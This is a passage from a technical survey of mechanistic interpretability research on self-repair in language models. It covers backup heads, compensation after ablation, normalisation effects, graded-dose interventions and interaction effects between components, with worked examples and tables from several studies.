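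Direct contributions to the logits also can't show whether the attention layer whose contribution grows only makes up the lost logit, or supplies information that the ablated layer would have passed to other layers as well.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time and looked for compensation. They used text from The Pile, a large, varied text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They tested three sizes of Pythia, two of GPT-2, and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for Pythia and GPT-2 and fewer for Llama. They used resample ablation with unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next word.

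Most heads contribute little directly on most tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. On those tokens, later components compensated for the ablation of many later-layer heads in every model. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely. For a single head in Pythia-410M, it could be absent on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another. When it was larger, ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct contributions, those contributions showed no clear correlation with the effect of ablation. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same lack of correlation when ablating whole layers. Since it also occurs with single heads, removing too much at once can't be the only reason for it.

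Rushing and Nanda found compensation even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and MLP run in parallel in that model, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's attention. Only the final normalisation can respond to the ablation.

We have already seen that recomputing the scale of the final stream can offset part of a loss. Rushing and Nanda write out the size of this effect. If $S$ is the scale in the clean run and $S'$ the scale after the ablation, then for a last-layer head in such a model

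$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so $S/S'$ is greater than 1. The network then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything the other components had written.

Suppose a logit is 12 and a head contributed 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is $0.02 \times 12 = 0.24$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by 0.27, about half of what the head contributed. If the ratio is 1.05, the terms are 0.60 and −0.525, and the logit rises by 0.075. A change of a few percent in the scale can reverse the sign of the ablation effect because the scale applies to the whole logit, while the head contributed only a small part of it.

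The reference value affects the scale. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. No later head or MLP had changed, so the rise came entirely from the normalisation.

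People quote Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30% for the overall share of compensation due to normalisation. The paper's introduction describes the figure that way, but the calculation in an appendix divides the part due to normalisation by the head's direct contribution. The difference can be large. If a head contributed 1 point, later parts of the network restored 0.5 points, and 0.3 of those 0.5 points came from normalisation, then normalisation would account for 30% of the direct contribution but 60% of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, because the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. They treat the number as a sign that the effect is real, not as a precise measurement.

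Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure by MLPs down to neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked, on each token, at the neuron whose change restored the logit most. This neuron usually lowered the correct logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole almost always raised the correct logit, so its total would not have revealed the neurons that lowered it. In Llama-7B, the neuron that restored the most, out of 11,008, restored at least 10% of one head's direct contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens.

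Those neurons were selected by ranking how much they helped, and in a layer with thousands of neurons, some will change in the helpful direction whatever the cause. Rushing and Nanda estimate that around 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed noticeably and that many of these changes cancelled out, so the largest helpful changes can add up to more than the layer's net compensation. There is also no fixed set of repair neurons, since no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where compensation for the Pythia-160M head was strongest. They concluded that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

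### Was the compensation there before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is a single explanation. They think later components already oppose the ablated component in the clean run, and that removing it releases this opposition rather than triggering a reaction. They say earlier studies couldn't detect this because each one compared a component that was fully present with one that was gone, and two points can't show whether a response is gradual or switches on when something breaks.

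They therefore changed the component by degrees. The task was to judge whether a statement is true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

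The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its clean activation. At $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's activation, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between them and so carries no information about which statement the model is reading. (A higher dose means less disturbance, which takes some getting used to.)

On this scale, any reference value $v$ is a dose of $\lambda(v) = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5, so zero ablation goes past the partner's value and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If the two activations are 3.2 and 2.8, the midpoint is still 3, but zero is a dose of −15. Mean ablation and resample ablation have the same problem, because the dose depends on the pair and the researcher doesn't choose it.

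Ahmad and colleagues applied this to instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that carries a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then scanned the weights for other units, which they call "directions", that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. These are mostly MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. Each writes a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by an activation that depends on the prompt.

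For every dose of the core, they measured each later direction's contribution by giving it the activation it has on the partner statement (with the partner's core dosed to match) and recording how much of the model's preference for the right verdict disappeared. For doses between −1 and 1, they describe the contribution of direction $r$ as a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

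In this affine law, the constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the contribution when the core carries no information, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the direction depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on. Of 81 directions after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

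According to the abstract, these 68 directions follow the affine law, but Ahmad and colleagues selected them by testing only whether the slope differed from zero, not how well a straight line fit. The evidence for a straight line comes from a separate test, in which they fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at ½ and −½ and compared the results with the lines' predictions. The lines explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama.

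This rules out a component that stays at its resting level until the core's signal has almost gone and then switches on at the same point for every statement. It doesn't show that the response is a straight line, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do reasonably well. A quadratic through the same three points left only about a sixth as much squared error as the line. Ahmad and colleagues report this and claim only that the response is smooth and close to linear. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the lines no longer fit for most directions because the response levels off.

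Every point in the test is an average over hundreds of statement pairs. If a direction switched on abruptly for each pair, but at a different dose each time, the average could still be a smooth and nearly straight line. Ruling out abrupt switching would also require seeing a gradual response on individual prompts.

### Which earlier findings does the affine law explain?

It explains erasure well. The clearest case is a neuron in layer 27 of Qwen. Its fitted contribution appears below, next to that of a direction from an attention head in layer 22 of Mistral. The paper classes both the neuron and the direction as counterweights.

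| Dose of the core | Qwen neuron | Mistral attention direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean run) | −2.95 | +0.22 |
| 0 (no information) | −1.79 | +0.30 |
| −1 (partner's value) | −0.63 | +0.39 |

The Qwen neuron pushes against the right verdict in the clean run and pushes less as the core's signal disappears. The same mechanism produces both behaviors, just as the same function $f = -x$ gives −3 at $x = 3$ and 0 at $x = 0$. The erasing MLPs in Chinchilla, the neurons in Pythia-160M and the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small all fit this description.

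The Mistral direction already supports the right verdict in the clean run, and supports it more after the core is disturbed. Its line fits less well than the Qwen neuron's, but the slope is reliably negative. The direction is a backup in the ordinary sense, and counts as a counterweight only because the definition depends on the slope and ignores the starting level. The toy model has the same ambiguity, since $f = -x$ and $f = u - x$ have the same slope, but the first opposes $x$ in the clean run and the second contributes nothing there. A fixed slope shows that the capacity to compensate exists before the ablation, but not that the component was opposing anything.

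Ahmad and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Using 300 pairs of sentences with the names exchanged, they intervened on name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 at graded strengths and measured the ten heads of the published circuit that lie in later layers. Seven of the ten responded linearly, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the backup Wang and colleagues reported occurs because ablation releases a coupling already active in the clean model.

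Head 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues had already identified as a suppressor, has by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The seven heads also include five of the seven backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The backup heads therefore seem to respond gradually, which adds to what was known, because the word "backup" suggests a switch. But McDougall and colleagues found no large negative contribution from these heads in the clean run, so gradual self-repair describes them better than released opposition.

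The sample is also small. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without the clean run, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes, and one head that the name movers cannot influence appeared to gain a reliable slope.

The two studies disagree less about normalisation than their percentages suggest. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change in a direction's contribution, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 4.5% is also the largest value among three example directions, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and it applies when the core is swapped towards its partner's value. A swap puts something else of similar or greater size in the stream, so there is no particular reason to expect the stream to shrink, whereas deletion tends to shrink it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their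 result does not contradict the earlier one, and they recommend freezing the scale in any experiment that deletes the core.

Differences in dose may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. On indirect object identification, mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on the dose scale for 8% of sentence pairs at head 9.9 and 40% at head 9.6. If the same procedure causes a mild disturbance on one prompt and an extreme one on another, the compensation will vary even when every later component follows a simple rule. This is harder to check on ordinary text because the scale requires a partner prompt that differs in one known respect, and a random sentence from The Pile has no such partner.

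No one has tested the affine law on the Hydra effect either. Ahmad and colleagues tested it on neurons and on directions inside heads and MLPs. Their only tasks were true-or-false verdicts, read at a single answer position, and indirect object identification. They acknowledge that the law may not hold for other tasks, especially those where a model writes longer text. Attention layer 20 in Chinchilla might respond in proportion to the loss, but so far we know its contribution only with the earlier layer intact and with that layer replaced.

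### Why would training produce compensation?

McGrath and colleagues raise the puzzle of why a network can survive ablation. Nobody ablates a model while it is being used, so parameters that compensate for ablation appear to be wasted. Some kinds of compensation are less puzzling than others.

The part of self-repair due to normalisation can be explained without reference to what training rewards. When an ablation makes the stream shorter, dividing by the stream's size scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves purposefully, but this finding made them more cautious. They now suspect that other instances of self-repair may be side effects of pushing a model into states it never reaches on real inputs.

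Erasure can be useful in the intact network. Head 10.7 lowers GPT-2 small's prediction error on ordinary text because it reduces overconfident predictions that a word will be repeated. If training favors this, compensation would follow as a side effect, since a component that responds to a prediction will respond less when the prediction is weaker. But McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why models develop such heads.

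Instruction tuning is not the source of the compensation either, since Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensating directions in the four models' base versions, which had only been pretrained. In Gemma, 11 directions opposed the right verdict in both versions, and all 11 switched to supporting it in both when the disturbance was strong enough.

The remaining case is components that start to help when another is missing. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers may work by iterative inference, meaning that the stream holds a current guess at the next word and each layer refines it. On this view, several heads can do the same job. The output of the first head to act also signals that the job is done, which suppresses the others. Ablating the first head removes this signal, so a later head does the job instead.

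They offer some evidence for this. When they added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to the head's own input, the head's direct contribution fell, and it fell further the more they added, as one would expect if the output makes other heads contribute less. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text even without any ablation. These heads also begin copying names on the indirect-object sentences if they receive the stream that the regular name movers read.

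Rushing and Nanda also list considerable evidence against the hypothesis. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, don't seem to have backups, and neither do heads that attend to the previous token. Some tasks involve several heads in a fixed order, which is hard to reconcile with each layer independently improving a guess. They call the hypothesis speculative, and it probably applies only to some heads.

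Another possibility is that training forces networks to cope with missing parts. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which encourages redundancy, caused GPT-2's backup heads. McGrath and colleagues found that Chinchilla 7B also compensates, although it was trained without dropout or random removal of layers, so a network can develop compensation without dropout. They say this disproves the suggestion, but dropout may still have contributed to compensation in GPT-2.

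McGrath and colleagues conjecture a replacement explanation. Gradient descent might occasionally break a component during training, when an update that improves something else damages it. A network with spare components would then lose less performance while it recovered, so training would favour redundancy, as it does under dropout. They call this "natural dropout". It would explain why a trained network can compensate for a missing component even though it never needs to in use, but they give no evidence that components break in this way, or often enough to matter.

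## Do the effects of separate components add up?

A backup head may have little effect until the heads it backs up are ablated, so ablating heads one at a time can miss their combined effect. For example, suppose two components have values $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 when ablated, and the output is $y = \max(a,b)$. Ablating either component alone leaves $y$ at 1, because the other is still 1, but ablating both lowers $y$ to 0. If the output is instead $y = ab$, ablating either component alone lowers $y$ to 0, and ablating both has the same effect.

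For the maximum, the separate effects add up to 0, but the joint effect is −1. For the product, they add up to −2, but the joint effect is again −1. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, so it is −1 for the maximum and +1 for the product.

### Noising and denoising

When the inputs are zeros and ones, the maximum is an OR gate and the product is an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda use these gates to show how much the measured effect of an intervention depends on the run in which it is made. Noising corrupts a component in the clean run, where $a = b = 1$, while denoising restores a component in a corrupted run, where $a = b = 0$.

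| Experiment | Change in $\max(a,b)$ | Change in $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: corrupt $a$ or $b$ alone | 0 | −1 |
| Noising: corrupt both | −1 | −1 |
| Denoising: restore $a$ or $b$ alone | +1 | 0 |
| Denoising: restore both | +1 | +1 |

Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of the AND gate but neither input of the OR gate, and denoising one at a time does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures can arise in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads back each other up.

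Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, make the same point in terms of sufficiency and necessity. Denoising finds activations that are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, and noising finds activations that are necessary for it. (The caption of their diagram swaps the two.) Whether an activation is sufficient or necessary depends on the state of the other components. Under the product, $a$ is sufficient for an output of 1 if $b$ is 1, but not if $b$ is 0.

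Running both experiments finds the inputs of either gate alone, but can miss inputs when a network combines the two gates. Let $y = a \cdot \max(b,c)$, with all three components at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting $b$ alone leaves $y$ at 1 because $c$ is still 1, and restoring $b$ alone leaves $y$ at 0 because $a$ is still 0. The same is true of $c$. Both experiments therefore miss $b$ and $c$, and only an experiment that changes two components at once can find them.

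### The interaction inside a single effect

The interactions discussed so far involve ablating two components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that noising a single component already involves an interaction between that component and what they call the bypass, which is everything that travels around the component to later layers, including the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer.

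Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $A(x)$ and $A(x')$ the component's activations on them. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE) of the prompt edit, and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{NIE} &= Y(x) - Y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A=A(x'))) \\ \mathrm{PIE} &= Y(x' \mid \mathrm{do}(A=A(x))) - Y(x') \end{aligned}$$

The interaction is the difference between them, so that $\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$:

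$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x' \mid \mathrm{do}(A=A(x))) - Y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A=A(x'))) + Y(x').$$

The NIE has the opposite sign to the ablation effect, so a positive NIE means the component was helping. If a prompt edit switches off both inputs of the OR gate, $a$ has an NIE of 0, a PIE of 1 and an INT of −1. For the AND gate, $a$ has an NIE of 1, a PIE of 0 and an INT of 1.

The NIE and the PIE are both total effects of changing the component's activation, the NIE on the clean prompt and the PIE on the corrupted one. INT measures how much the total effect depends on the context. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that ignoring INT inflates or deflates the estimate, which is true if the goal is to estimate the PIE. The word "pure" means only that the bypass stays at its corrupted value, which is one context among others.

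### When the interaction is small

The size of INT depends on three things: how far the prompt edit moves the component's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the rest of the network is. Write $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ for the two movements, and let $\Psi$ be the function that takes the residual stream after the component to the output. If $\Psi$ is twice differentiable, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|.$$

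In the four runs that define INT, the stream's values are the corners of a parallelogram $P$, and $\bar H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives averaged over $P$. Suppose the stream has two entries and the output is their product. The component writes the first entry, the bypass carries the second, and the edit changes each by 1. The mixed second derivative is 1, so INT is the product of the two changes, which is 1. If the edit changes each entry by 0.5 instead, INT is 0.25.

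INT is zero if the edit doesn't change the component or doesn't change the bypass. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes add up, as they do whenever $\Psi$ is a linear function plus a constant.

Additive effects are common in transformers compiled from known programs with the tool Tracr. Tracr stores each of a program's variables in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs and found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of them. Researchers use compiled models as benchmarks for circuit-finding methods, so a method that ignores interactions can do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained model.

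In trained models, interactions can change which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average NIE and again by its average PIE, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree completely:

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
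| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year, first year changed to end in "01" | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced by unrelated ones | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced by unrelated ones | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year, first year changed to end in "01" | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

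The rankings agree best when the edit is smallest, as the bound suggests. The low values in larger models may overstate the disagreement, because Spearman correlation gives the order of two negligible heads as much weight as the order of two important ones. A model with many negligible heads could therefore have a low correlation even if both rankings had mostly the same heads at the top.

### What the interaction looks like in GPT-2 small

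The results for single heads are easier to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts for the indirect object task and replaced every name with an unrelated one in the corrupted prompts. The effects below are changes in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.

| Head | Role in the published circuit | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
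| 9.6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect that a name has occurred twice | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Lowers the logit of the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by more than 2.5 points, the largest gain for any of the model's 144 heads. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.3. Restoring head 9.6 also raises the logit difference, but so does corrupting it in the clean run, by almost half a point. A researcher who used only noising (corrupting heads in the clean run) would conclude that this name mover makes the model worse at the task.

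Conversely, head 5.5 ranks second among the heads by NIE, but restoring it in the corrupted run has almost no effect. No name occurs twice in the corrupted prompt, so the mechanism for handling repeated names has no repeated name to process.

Neither ranking recovers the published circuit of 26 heads. The top 26 by PIE include the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, ranked between 4th and 12th, but only one of the nine early heads that detect and track the repeated name. The top 26 by NIE include all nine early heads, but the four backups fall to between 15th and 128th. Both rankings also use averages over very different prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

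Choosing a corrupted prompt that keeps interactions small doesn't solve the problem. When the edit only swaps the two names, NIE and PIE nearly agree, but all four of the circuit's induction heads, including head 5.5, rank outside the top 26 by NIE. A name still occurs twice after the swap, so the edit barely tests the mechanism that detects repetition.

### Ablating groups of heads

Interactions also arise between the components that a researcher ablates together. For two components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write

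$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{A,B\}) = \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B),$$

where $Y(\varnothing)$ is the output of the clean run and $Y(\{A,B\})$ is the output with both components corrupted. The cross-interaction xINT is how much more $A$ matters once $B$ is gone, and equally how much more $B$ matters once $A$ is gone. It compares losses, so it is +1 for the OR gate and −1 for the AND gate, the reverse of INT. Larger groups need a term for every subset of two or more components, which for 26 heads means about 67 million terms.

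The total of these terms can be large enough that ablating more components does less harm. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting all the heads also caused a smaller drop than corrupting the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompts. Corrupting just the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the two groups is $3.68 - 4.75 - 1.44 \approx -2.5$.

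The other 118 heads therefore help the model while the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. This makes sense if the clean logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured. Corrupting every head would then bring the difference to about zero, as expected when no head carries information about the right name. Corrupting only the circuit would leave the model favouring the wrong name by a logit difference of about 1.

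The sign of a cross-interaction can suggest how two components are related. In the task of completing a later year, corrupting MLP 1 reduced performance by 0.37 and corrupting MLP 2 reduced it by 0.52. Corrupting both reduced it by 1.11, more than the sum, so the two MLPs seem to overlap in function. MLP 0 has negative cross-interactions with each of the next three MLPs, as one would expect if they depend on its output.

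A positive sign doesn't always mean redundancy, though. Head 8.6 has a positive cross-interaction with head 10.7, which suppresses the right name. Without head 8.6, the harm from head 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62, so head 10.7's NIE moves up towards zero. This change counts as positive even though head 10.7 now matters less.

### Ablating twice to find a backup

If a researcher already knows some of the heads that do a job, there is a cheaper way to look for their backups than testing every subset. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure each remaining head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the known heads ablated. They call the known heads the primary set $S$. The score of a candidate $u$ is

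$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}),$$

where $z_0$ is the vector of clean logits and the other subscripts list the ablated heads. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

This is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the clean probabilities $p_i$ and averaged over prompts. Like the centred logit, it is unaffected by a shift that is equal for every token, but it differs in giving almost no weight to implausible tokens. It also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a head has started to help or to do harm.

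Gong and colleagues prove that some information about the intact model is not enough to identify a backup. In their example, the contribution to a logit is

$$q + (1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is ablated, and $b$ is a backup with activation 1. (For zeros and ones, this is the OR gate again.) A second component $n$ also has activation 1 but affects nothing. In the intact model, $b$ and $n$ have the same activation, the same gradient of zero and the same ablation effect of zero. Any score computed from those three quantities must therefore give them the same value. After the experimenter ablates the primary set, $q = 0$, the contribution equals $b$, and ablating $b$ now has an effect.

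They tested the method on the indirect object task, using the three name movers as the primary set and checking the results against the eight backup heads from the published circuit. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. To check that the result depends on which heads are ablated first, they also tried 16 sets of three other heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, and the AUC fell to about 0.40.

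Only 8 of the 141 candidates are documented backups, so even with an AUC of 0.941, the shortlist has many false positives. The top eight candidates included four of the documented backups, and the top twenty about six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be backups that nobody has documented.

The proof also covers only what researchers can learn from one component's activation, gradient and ablation effect, though its wording might suggest a broader scope. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their outputs varies with the size of the name movers' outputs. This method requires no ablation and scored 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name scored 0.96, but this requires already knowing how a name mover works.

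Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups do the repairing, which agreement with the answer key doesn't establish. They ablated the name movers and froze the documented backups at their clean outputs, which prevented the backups from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating only the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, ablating only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven lowered it by 1.30. Each group mostly compensates when the other is ablated, so neither appears to matter much when ablated alone.

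### Do the two papers disagree about the backups?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same eight heads and found that several don't behave like backups. The second number in each row below is the head's NIE plus its cross-interaction with the three name movers.

| Backup head | Loss from corrupting it, name movers intact | Loss from corrupting it, name movers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
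| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 are three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, but their effects are about the same with or without the name movers. This seems hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.941.

Gong and colleagues set heads to a reference value of zero by default, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from a matching sentence with unrelated names. Gong and colleagues repeated their test with mean, resampled and random Gaussian values, and the AUC ranged from 0.941 to 0.974. The ranking is therefore not specific to zero ablation. But none of these alternatives came from a matching sentence, so the tests don't rule out an effect of the reference value.

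The output measure is probably a bigger difference between the two studies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the logit difference between the two names, and Gong and colleagues measured the change in the whole distribution of next tokens. For every documented backup, less than 1% of that change's squared magnitude lay in the direction that separates the two names. A head can therefore get a high score from conditional co-ablation while its effect on the logit difference hardly changes.

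Gong and colleagues also report the logit difference in one experiment, which allows a closer comparison. With zero ablation, ablating a backup lowered it by an average of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 once the name movers were removed. In the table, the average drop rises from 0.056 to 0.189. On this measure, both studies find that the average backup matters more without the name movers. More than half of the increase in the table comes from head 11.2, which favours the wrong name in the intact model.

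So the papers agree more about the group than about its members, and an AUC over eight heads can be high even if some of them don't respond. Some heads' effects may stay flat because Wang and colleagues picked out the backups by their direct effects after an ablation, whereas the table gives total effects. If the name movers are gone and a researcher then corrupts one backup, the other seven can compensate, so the corrupted backup's total effect may not grow even if it had been writing more to the output. Neither paper reports testing the same heads with both reference values and both output measures, which would show how much each choice matters.

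### Why can a sum still predict well?

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, found that adding up the effects of components can still give surprisingly good predictions. The general task, which they call component modelling, is to predict a model's output on one example from a list of the ablated components.

Their method gives each component a score and predicts the output by adding up the scores of the components that remain, plus a constant. To find the scores for one image, they ablated between 50,000 and 200,000 random subsets, depending on the model, recorded the output each time and fitted a linear regression. The output was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. They then tested the predictions on new random subsets:

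| Model and training data | Components | Share ablated | Correlation, fitted scores | Correlation, single-ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |

All three models are image classifiers, though the method was also applied to language models. Ablating a component meant setting its weights to zero, not its activation. The predictions got worse when the test subsets were larger than those used for fitting. With 10% of components ablated, the correlation fell to 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.58 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

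The last column of the table is the closest to ordinary ablation. It scores each component by the effect of ablating it alone, and it does worse than the fitted scores in every model. If effects added up, these scores would predict perfectly. The fitted scores do better because they measure how much a component matters on average when 5% or 10% of the others are missing. Correlation also misses errors of scale, so predictions that were all half the true size would still correlate perfectly.

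Suppose an experimenter ablates $a$ and $b$ independently, each in 10% of runs, and fits such a regression to each gate. For the OR gate, the regression gives each component a score of 0.1, whereas ablating either one alone has an effect of 0. But it explains only about 18% of the variance in the OR gate's output, compared with about 95% for the AND gate. The OR gate's output changes only when both components are ablated, which happens in 1% of runs.

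A linear model can thus be accurate for random subsets while missing most of what redundant components do. Consistent with this, Gong and colleagues found that the effect of ablating all the name movers and backups together was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of a random set of the same size were approximately additive. Sums are therefore more reliable for predicting the effect of ablating random components than for testing a proposed circuit, whose components are likely to depend on one another.

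### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known that asking "what if this had not happened?" gives odd answers when an event has more than one possible cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their examples to neural networks. Mueller starts from David Lewis's account, on which an event depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. An ablation directly tests whether the event would occur without the cause.

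Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither rock. This is called overdetermination, and it has the same structure as the OR gate.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. This is preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. He says that simple ablations would discover the component that acts first but not its backup, which is right only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, ablating either component alone changes nothing, just as stopping Suzy alone would not have saved the bottle.

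Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. He thought that the contributions of several causes to the same effect would usually add up, so that each cause had a measurable effect of its own. The overlapping MLPs in the year task don't demonstrate overdetermination, because corrupting either one has a clear effect. Head 9.9 is stronger evidence, because its PIE is almost nine times its NIE, but the interaction could come from backups that respond only when the head is missing.

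He recommends both ablating a component where it is active and activating it where it isn't. This finds the inputs of an OR gate, but both tests miss some components, as in $a \cdot \max(b,c)$.

### Causes of causes

An outcome can also depend on an event without depending on that event's cause. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, an early component in a network can have no total effect on the output even if it strongly affects a later component that strongly affects the output.

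Searching only for effects on the output can therefore miss the steps that produce an intermediate result. Earlier researchers had studied how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists and found a feature in layer 3 that responds to sequences. In their circuit, nothing led into this feature. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on the feature's activation instead of on the logits. He found a chain that runs from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

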